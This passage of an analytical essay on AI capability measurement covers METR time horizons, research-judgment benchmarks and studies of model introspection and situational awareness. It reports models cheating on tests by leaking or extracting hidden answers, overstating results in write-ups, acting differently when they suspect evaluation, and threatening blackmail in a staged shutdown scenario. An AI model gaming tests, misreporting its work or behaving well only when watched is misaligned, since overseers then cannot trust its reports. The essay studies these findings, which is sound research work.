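| 8.7 hours | 80% | 73% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 108 hours | 6% | 23% |

The METR-style curve is flatter, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on very long ones. The main reason is probably that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

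A simple mixture of two kinds of task produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks suit a model and half don't, and its 50% horizon is 200 hours on the first half and eight hours on the second, with a constant failure rate per hour within each half. Over all tasks, its 50% horizon is then about 27 hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 5.5 hours. At 5.5 hours, it completes 98% of the suitable tasks and 62% of the others, for an average of 80%.

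The fitting method may also lower the 80% horizon. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* suggested that a few odd failures on very short tasks can have this effect. The method fits one slope to tasks of all lengths, so a failure on a two-second task flattens the whole curve.

The reason for the gap affects whether users can work around it. If failures were random, a user could run the agent again and keep the successful attempt, but that doesn't help with a task the model always fails.

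Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI is far less reliable at real work than these figures suggest. He compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from METR's data and another index, with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times the one from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from Google's (about 9 minutes).

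This is a serious challenge to the extrapolation, but METR did not measure an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam also discusses the objection that everyday requests can be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under a constant failure rate, that alone would cut the 80% horizon of a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours from 8.7 hours to 2.4. If 20% are impossible, even a model that never makes a mistake would reach only 80%. The internal data is therefore good evidence that real work goes wrong much more often than benchmark tasks do, but weaker evidence about how long a model can pursue a clear goal.

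### Too few long tasks

The longest tasks matter most for testing the latest models, but METR has had few of them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

*How to game the METR plot* made a similar complaint about the tasks that separated the models of 2025. Only 14 were one to four hours long, a small sample on which to base claims about when AGI will arrive. A developer could also raise its model's score by training heavily on the kinds of task in that range, without making the model better at much else.

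By early 2026, the models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally, but reports that of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Those results support the claim of rapid progress better than the point estimate does. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the 27-hour figure required new ones.

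Choices in the analysis matter more when there are few tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in the curve fitting. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The results establish the rate of progress better than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

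Even if AI time horizons double steadily, ability might not improve steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes part of the earlier growth look less impressive, but it has less bearing on recent growth, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with length outside the range of two to 30 minutes.

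### Tasks with full instructions

METR's tasks come with all the information needed to do them and a clear test of success. An employee usually has to find out what the customer wants, what a colleague tried last year and whether the job is worth doing. METR likens the people it times on its tasks to new hires or freelancers who know nothing about the project.

Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming tasks to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates were in line with what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held for longer work, a task that took a contractor 27 hours would take someone who knew the project between 1.5 and 5.4 hours.

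Kwa and colleagues also scored tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved about as fast on both, with no sign of a plateau. This favors a difference of degree between humans and AI systems, at least over the range of messiness tested. All of the tasks were scored automatically, so none was as messy as Nina's decision about veterinarians.

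AI systems still do less well in tests on actual work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### How to count cheating

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR reported that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

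Suppose an agent passes 12 of 20 tasks of a certain length but cheats on three of the 12. Its success rate is 60% if the cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure, and 53% (9 of 17) if the evaluator drops those three tasks. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks if cheating counts as failure, and longer under the other two rules.

None of the rules is clearly right. An agent that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so a zero may understate its ability. Dropping the task ignores the attempt, which an employer would care about a great deal. Finding an unguarded answer can also take skill at planning. Evaluators also have to catch the cheating, and METR has human reviewers check the runs that its software flags.

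## Judgment when feedback is slow or missing

Deciding whether to sell her software to veterinarians is a judgment task for Nina, because she can't test this week whether she chose well. Judgment tasks are the most plausible place to look for a remaining gap between people and AI systems, because much of the recent progress in code and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which requires a way to score the system's attempts.

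### Why a missing score matters

Scores are cheap for code and proofs. For a choice of direction, the result may take years to arrive, and luck affects it.

Suppose one way of choosing markets succeeds 55% of the time and another succeeds 45% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 390 tries of each, or 780 in total, to tell which is better. A developer could finish them in a little over two hours if each try were a ten-second run of a program, but Nina would need about 1,560 years if she entered one market every two years.

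Slow results also make it hard to tell which decisions caused them. A company that fails after two years has made hundreds of decisions, and the failure doesn't show which of them were wrong.

Developers can replace the missing result with the opinion of a judge, either an expert or another model. Opinions are quick to get, but training then rewards whatever the judge rates highly. Suppose a judge gives a research proposal one point for a better experiment and two for a more confident summary. If both take the same effort, training will mostly produce confident summaries.

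Progress has been fastest where results are easy to score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Progress did not accelerate on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, though there was only about a year of earlier data to compare with. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that benchmark's format.

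People, like AI systems, rarely get quick feedback on large decisions. A scientist might finish a few dozen projects in a career, too few to learn from results alone. Much of a scientist's judgment must come from advisers, colleagues' failures and smaller decisions that did get feedback. A model can also learn from other people's experience, although published papers mostly describe what worked. The lack of a score seriously hinders training that depends on one, but it doesn't prove that models can't acquire judgment.

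### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November 2026 update, the source of the 27-hour time horizon, also included judgment tasks from AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. To design a good evaluation, a model has to decide what is worth measuring and foresee how it might mislead people.

METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America quotes both phrases but also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both could be true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to run. METR's wording is more informative because it shows the improvement, whereas "none useful" would have described the models of a year earlier just as well.

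In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset from the AI safety group Redwood Research that METR (2026) had used in September to test Opus 5.5. According to Epoch AI, LMCA contains 560 texts that take a position on subjects such as decision theory, and 1,461 arguments against those positions. Experts rated each argument, and a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and theirs. The experts may disagree about whether a position is right but can still judge whether a particular argument against it is good.

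The 1,461 arguments have only 2,140 expert ratings, so more than half of them must have just one. This limits how high any score can go. Suppose each rating is half true quality and half personal quirk, so that two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5. Even a perfect judge of quality would then correlate with a single expert at only √0.5, or about 0.71. A model that scored 0.6 would predict an expert's ratings better than another expert could, even though its score would look mediocre. But this noise lowers the scores of people and models alike, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse.

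METR had seen a similar weakness in June. Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, METR (2026) found that it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. A later version, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

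### Choosing between research proposals

A researcher who picks a bad project can waste months on it, however well the work goes. An AI agent that runs many projects at once could waste much more. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark from 1,099 real research proposals, warn that agents without a reliable first filter may scale up flawed methods.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgment in *TASTE* (August 2026). They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

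The models had to predict which of two proposals a researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, with Fable 5 the highest. Random guessing would give 50%.

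Even 60% is weak evidence of ability. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if 19 people answered 92 questions by flipping coins, the best would reach about 60% roughly half the time. But Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the maximum, and it improved by the same amount when it rated proposals one at a time. This suggests it had some ability.

Newer models did not improve on it. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two other newer models had scored near chance. Astra's score of below 50% on so few pairs may be bad luck, but it could also mean that the model consistently prefers the features experts dislike.

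Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some models changed their estimated probability of a preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. This tendency may come from training, since developers reward models for answering the user's question.

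### How noisy the experts are

The 77% figure applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear. Before the discussions, when preferences were counted regardless of confidence, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after a discussion, and the rule about score gaps raised it further.

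*TASTE* shows that experts outperform models on clear cases, but not whether anyone can judge ordinary ones. The proposals may have been unusually hard to tell apart because the same model wrote all of them.

A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. With a day per proposal, both might have done better, and the gap between them could have widened or closed.

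Agreeing with experts is also different from being right. Anthropic explains that human judgment is the only standard available for the tasks that are hardest to verify, so the benchmark concentrates on cases where people agree. But nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. A model with excellent but unusual judgment would get a low score, as would a model with no judgment.

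*TastyBench* tested models against an outcome instead of an opinion, by asking them to predict which papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly at this too. *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of good research taste, which is a reasonable concern, since a paper can attract citations because its subject is fashionable.

### Whole research projects

Tests on whole projects avoid some of these problems, because the agent has to produce something rather than just express a preference. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments.

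GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method did, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so a judge who read only the write-ups would have rewarded them for gains they had not made. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence that models can invent such a method themselves.

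In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, and the original authors may have been hard to satisfy because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Even so, the agents completed the engineering but fell short on the research, which matches METR's experience with Mythos 5.

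### When researchers supply the score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, another study from August 2026, had a very different result. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

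Finding such a method seems at least as hard as choosing between two proposals. But someone had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them, so the agents could try an idea and see whether it worked.

Testing can make up for poor judgment, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an expert's idea reduces a failure by 10 points on average, while an agent's idea reduces it by an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.

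| How the agent chooses an idea | Average reduction |
|---|---|
| Picks one at random | 5.0 |
| Compares two and is right 60% of the time | 5.6 |
| Compares two and is right 77% of the time | 6.5 |
| Compares two and is always right | 7.8 |
| Tests 100 and keeps the best | 17.5 |

By assumption, the agent is a worse thinker than the expert, and it would do worse even if it could always pick the better of two ideas. If it can test 100 ideas accurately, it easily does better than the expert. But if the tests are flawed, it will tend to choose ideas that exploit the flaws.

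The study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues is therefore strong evidence that AI agents can make progress on a measurable research problem, but much weaker evidence that they could have chosen the problem.

### Business strategy

Research on business decisions also depends heavily on expert ratings. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes an experiment in which 976 managers worked on a strategic problem alone, with GPT-4o, or with a set of AI assistants built to guide them through a theory of how the business would create value.

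GPT-4o modestly but reliably improved the managers' strategies, according to expert ratings. The purpose-built assistants didn't improve strategies on average, though they did help experienced managers. Highly educated managers became more confident without producing better strategies, which is worrying because people are slow to find out whether a strategy was wrong. The experiment used an old model and tested AI as an assistant, so it doesn't show whether Nina should let a current model decide for her.

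The article also reviews studies closer to that question. Csaszar and colleagues found that language models matched entrepreneurs and investors at assessing ideas for new companies. Doshi and colleagues found that a single AI evaluation of a strategy could be erratic and biased, but that many evaluations combined were reliable.

Combining evaluations improves accuracy when their errors are independent. If each of 25 independent evaluations has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. But combining them doesn't correct an error that every evaluation shares, such as overvaluing proposals that answer the question closely. This may be why asking Fable 5 repeatedly can't simply raise its 60% on *TASTE* to 85%.

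### Difficulty or measurability

Models did better on the task that was far harder for humans, so difficulty for humans doesn't explain these results. An AI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to resolve for 80 years. Models did little better than chance in *TASTE*, where the human researchers had as little as six months' experience and spent ten minutes on each proposal. A proof can be checked, but only opinions were available in *TASTE*.

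Measurability doesn't fully explain them either. A training method has a measurable effect, and the models in Epoch's test could run experiments, but they still achieved little of the improvement that humans did. Experiments that cost money allow far fewer attempts than a program that checks a proof in seconds. An agent with a limited budget has to judge which ideas to test, even though the final result has a clear score.

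The resources needed to get a reliable score therefore seem to matter more than whether one exists. This would also explain why automated researchers did well with small models, whose experiments take little compute. The evidence doesn't establish this explanation, because the studies also differ in their models, harnesses and subjects. A better test would give the same agents the same research problem with budgets of 10, 100 and 1,000 experiments. If they caught up with experts as the budget grew, scarce feedback would be the main obstacle. If not, they would be missing something else, perhaps the ability to think of the right idea.

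### The "growing chasm"

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's results support the claim that there is a gap, and the rapid rise in time horizons makes it plausible that the gap is growing. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks.

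A model can improve on open-ended tasks while falling further behind its own performance on verifiable ones. If its success rate rises from 40% to 90% on verifiable tasks and from 10% to 30% on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 30 points to 60 even though open-ended performance triples. Success on verifiable tasks can't exceed 100%, so the gap would eventually shrink if open-ended performance kept rising.

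*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a forum post, argues that people overlook improvement in judgment because they ask only whether the output is good enough to use. Its author asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper. In the experiment, an honest program and a dishonest one argue over which digit an image shows, taking turns revealing pixels to a judge that sees only six pixels. The author listed 14 requirements for a correct version and let each model try three times.

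The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but the ability seems to appear suddenly because almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole. Some models came very close, writing versions that looked right except for a missing minus sign, which made the two programs cooperate instead of compete. The author adds that the task would have looked impossible to score in 2023, because the attempts were too poor for any check to tell the better ones from the worse.

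This is a good reason to distrust verdicts such as "none useful", and METR's move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar fits it well. It is less convincing as a prediction about judgment in general, because the task was to write a program for an experiment that people had already designed and published. The author could draw up the requirements from a finished example, which nobody has when choosing what to study next.

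*TASTE* is also evidence against steady hidden progress, since it gives credit for every correct pair and the newest models still scored no better than chance. With 92 pairs, though, it could easily miss a small improvement.

Poor judgment hasn't prevented AI from speeding up research that people direct. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a METR study of Anthropic from early November. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's work probably caused most of the acceleration. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether judgment was among them.

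## What AI systems know about their goals and situation

Suppose Nina tells an AI agent to sign 50 veterinary clinics by December. Each clinic costs her $60 a month to serve and normally pays $100. By late November, the agent has signed 30 and can get the other 20 only by charging them $30 a month, which would cut her monthly profit from $1,200 to $600. An agent that represents only the number 50 will offer the discount, but one that also represents why Nina wanted 50 clinics can notice that the target no longer serves its purpose, weigh growth against profit, or ask her which matters more.

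Goal awareness is a system's ability to accurately represent and report what it is pursuing, and to use that knowledge when it acts. A system can be very competent without it. Deep Blue, for example, searched for the best move without representing that it was playing chess. A grandmaster playing a six-year-old might lose on purpose because she knows the point of this game is to keep the child interested. Deep Blue had no representation of why a game was being played, so engineers would have had to change its scoring to make it lose.

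### Four meanings of "having a goal"

People use the phrase for at least four things:

- An objective built in by training. AlphaZero's training rewarded wins, but the finished network didn't need to contain any description of that objective.
- A goal represented from a prompt. If a user asks a model to make a program run twice as fast, the model can restate the goal, split it into steps and check its work against it.
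- Accurate reports of one's own tendencies, as when a person who gambles too much admits it.
- Choosing one's own goals, as when a lawyer decides to become a baker.

A system can have any of these without the others. GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted to solve a task, but it hid code in its submissions to reveal METR's secret tests. This behavior fitted a different objective, that of passing the tests, which reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks tends to reward.

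### When it is useful to attribute goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance is to use the laws of physics, for example to predict that a dropped cup will fall. The design stance is to assume that a thing will work as its makers intended, for example that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as an agent that will do whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires.

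One of Dennett's examples was a chess computer. Nobody could trace its circuits quickly enough to predict its next move, but a chess player can assume that it "wants" to win and predict that it will take an undefended queen. For Dennett, a system has goals if this method predicts its behavior well. A lectern doesn't qualify, because saying that it wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what physics already predicts.

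The intentional stance also helps people decide which goal to attribute to a system. Employees talked Claude Sonnet 3.7 into giving them discount codes for its office shop. People would have expected this if they assumed that it wanted to please whoever was talking to it, but not if they assumed that it wanted the shop to make a profit.

Critics object that talk of goals merely describes behavior. A river flows as if it wanted to reach the sea, but it has no desires. Dennett replied that a pattern is real if people who ignore it make worse predictions. That is a good reason to keep talking about goals, but it doesn't settle how a system works inside, since two people may take the same route to the hardware store when only one of them has a map.

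Researchers can examine the internal activity of language models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a technique that finds, for each word, the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. When researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently, the pattern for "soccer" was active before it answered. They replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", and Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby. In another test, they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. These patterns therefore help produce Claude's answers, so calling them the model's thoughts is more than a convenient way to describe its behavior.

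The evidence about goals is less direct. Anthropic's researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to sabotage code. When the model began answering ordinary coding requests, its internal patterns for "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" were active, which didn't happen in an unmodified model. This suggests that the planted goal had left a trace inside the model. But the model could instead have recognized sabotage in what it was about to write, without representing sabotage as its aim.

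### Models that describe their own training

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe tendencies that nobody has described to them. They used fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small set of examples. In one experiment, the examples showed risky economic choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one. None of the examples described the model as risk-seeking. When the researchers later asked the models about themselves, the models described themselves as risk-seeking.

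Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They asked, for example, whether the model preferred risk or safety, and had it rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. All the answers fitted the training. In a second setting, they trained a model to write insecure code, and 85% of its answers about its code were accurate. In a third, a model learned to avoid a particular word while getting its conversation partner to say it. The model described this aim correctly in 66% of answers when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring". In one question, the model had to pick the word from a list of ten, so a guess would be right 10% of the time.

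These reports are accurate, but the models may not have examined themselves to produce them. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. If that pattern pushes the model toward everything connected with risk, it will make both risky choices and the word "risk" more likely. The model would then describe itself correctly without having checked how it behaves. The patterns for risk and insecure code were also unrelated, so the researchers found no general faculty of self-knowledge behind both.

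The results in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) are harder to explain as a push toward one idea. The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between condos. Each character weighed five features, with weights set at random from −100 to +100. In a simplified example with two features, Macbeth might give natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40.

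| Condo | Light | Ceiling height | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | 0.9 × −40 = −36 | 4 |
| B | 0.3 × 80 = 24 | 0.2 × −40 = −8 | 16 |

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices per character, such as Macbeth choosing a darker condo with a lower ceiling over a brighter one with a higher ceiling. They never showed it how heavily each character weighed each feature. They then had it make new choices and calculated from those choices the weights it was using. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it weighed each feature.

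The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54. The correlation was only 0.10 for GPT-4o without the fine-tuning, so common sense about condos does not explain the result. After the researchers trained the model on correct reports for half of the characters, its correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. This training also made its reports about its original preferences more accurate. The model could evidently report much more about its choices than a single word such as "risk", though Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that it introspects.

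### Detecting a planted thought

A model could also learn to make true statements about itself without consulting its internal state. For example, it might say it is a language model because its developer trained it to say so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study first published in October 2025, tried to rule this out by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its statements about itself changed too.

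Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity as it prepared to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that represented bread. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning bread, and then named it correctly. Otherwise, the model could have inferred the injection from its own mention of bread.

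Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best location and strength for the injection. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. The injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward saying yes doesn't explain its reports. But when the test didn't mention injection and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the model showed signs of introspection in just two of 50 trials.

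In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer, then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but if he also injected the pattern for bread into its earlier activity, it accepted the word as intentional. The model was therefore checking its earlier internal state to some extent.

Later studies confirmed part of this. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best location, one of them, Qwen3, reported an injection 54% of the time, but it never named the right concept more than 14% of the time. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and then make up the content.

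The controls also give reason for caution about the detection rates. With one setting, Qwen3 said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so the effect did not disappear, but some of the "yes" answers were probably a side effect of the disturbance.

The rates also depend on what models have learned to say about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that, after pretraining alone, the open model Gemma 3 claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. After further training, its false reports disappeared. The researchers then weakened the model's tendency to refuse requests, which raised its detection rate from 11% to 64% and its false reports from zero to 7%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised another model's detection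 rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by having it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

A low score can therefore mean that a model has learned to deny having internal states, and Lindsey's 20% is not an upper limit. Ordinary training produces the ability and small changes strengthen it, so the difference between humans and AI systems looks more like one of degree than of kind. The ability is also modest, since noticing the word "bread" takes much less self-knowledge than knowing why one recommended a business plan.

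### How well people know themselves

People often don't know why they made a choice either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, which *Stranger than Fiction* describes, shoppers chose among four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical, and strongly favored the pair on the far right. When researchers asked why, the shoppers gave reasons, but none of them mentioned the position.

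People will even defend choices they didn't make. In the first study of "choice blindness", researchers asked participants to pick the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants noticed the swap in only 13% of trials. In most of the others, they explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. The model that accepted "bread" as its own word behaved similarly, but only after Lindsey had altered its internal state, whereas the researchers in the face study only swapped photographs.

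The stockings study proves less than people often think. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical readings of the study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. The shoppers may have known exactly what they thought and felt about the stockings without knowing that the stockings' position had influenced them. The four pairs were also identical, so the shoppers had no real differences to weigh.

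People know much more about their choices when the options do differ. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or movies that varied in nine features, then report how much each feature had mattered. Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o a similar test.

| Who reported | Choices | Correlation with actual weights |
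|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 kinds of decision | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o after training on correct reports | 100 kinds of decision | 0.74 |
| People | Homes, two studies | 0.80 and 0.86 |
| People | Movies | 0.57 |

The comparison in the table somewhat favors the people. The human figures are averages of each person's own correlation, and about half of those choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. When the researchers analyzed everyone's answers together, which is closer to how Plunkett and colleagues treated the model, the relationship was weaker, at 0.52 to 0.74. The people had also just made the choices they were describing, whereas the model had to report without seeing any of its choices. On the other hand, GPT-4o was describing invented characters, while the people were describing themselves.

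Even so, a 2024 model with some practice was roughly as accurate as people on this narrow kind of question. People have only limited knowledge of their own minds, and AI systems also have something about themselves to know.

### Knowing about one's situation

Situational awareness means that a system knows what it is, can work out what circumstances it is in, and acts on that knowledge. The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) was an early attempt to measure it. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes the dataset as having seven task categories and more than 13,000 questions, which test models on question answering and instruction following. Such a test can show that a model has information about itself, but strategic awareness, as Carlsmith uses the term, also requires the model to use that information.

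How models behave when they may be taking a test is evidence about whether they use what they know about their situation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, covers tests in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

That is strong evidence that the model can think about its own circumstances without being asked to. It is weaker evidence that the model knows when it is being tested, because every conversation was a test, and a model that always suspected one would have scored 100%. Suppose one session in 100 is a test, and the model suspects a test in 96% of the tests and 10% of the ordinary sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions, it would correctly suspect a test in about 96 and wrongly suspect one in about 990, so more than nine in ten of its suspicions would be mistaken.

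A model's belief that it is being tested may also change what it does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task's prompt saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked partly as a hint that good behavior mattered. Either way, the newer model made much more use of a fact about its situation.

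Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did so, but its internal activity included the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers turned off the patterns connected with recognizing a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its belief that the situation was staged therefore seems to have affected its decision, though removing several patterns at once could also have disturbed its judgment in other ways.

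### Whether strategy requires goals of one's own

Generals and consultants can be excellent strategists without sharing the aims of the governments and boards they plan for. An AI agent could likewise run a good campaign for Nina's company without caring, in any sense, whether dentists or veterinarians have appointment software.

Strategy requires a goal that stays the same long enough to plan around. Suppose an agent summarizes its own notes 100 times during a year, and each summary has a 1% chance of garbling the goal. The original goal would have only a 37% chance of surviving the year (0.99¹⁰⁰). But the software that runs the model can easily prevent this by storing the original instruction word for word and showing it to the model at every step. The lack of a lasting goal inside the model is therefore not much of an obstacle to strategy.

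Giving the agent what it needs is harder when its instruction doesn't cover the situation. If Nina asked it to grow the company and a competitor then offers to buy the business, the instruction doesn't determine whether to accept. That depends on what she wants most from the company. An agent that recognizes this can ask her, and then it needs no preference of its own. If it can't reach her, it has to infer what she would want. Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games also had to infer a goal, but they soon found out from the game whether they were right.

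Autonomy includes choosing one's own goals. The experiments on self-knowledge don't test this, because researchers picked the taste for risk, the condo weights and the injected word. People don't fully choose their goals either, since many come from their bodies and upbringing. But those goals return without anyone writing them down, and a person who finishes one project soon wants to do something else. An AI agent usually stops until somebody gives it another prompt. A developer could change that by having the harness prompt the model for its next goal, and the model would produce an answer. Deciding whether that answer was good would be one of the hardest kinds of judgment task, because no client's wishes could settle it.

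## Whether scaling closes the gap

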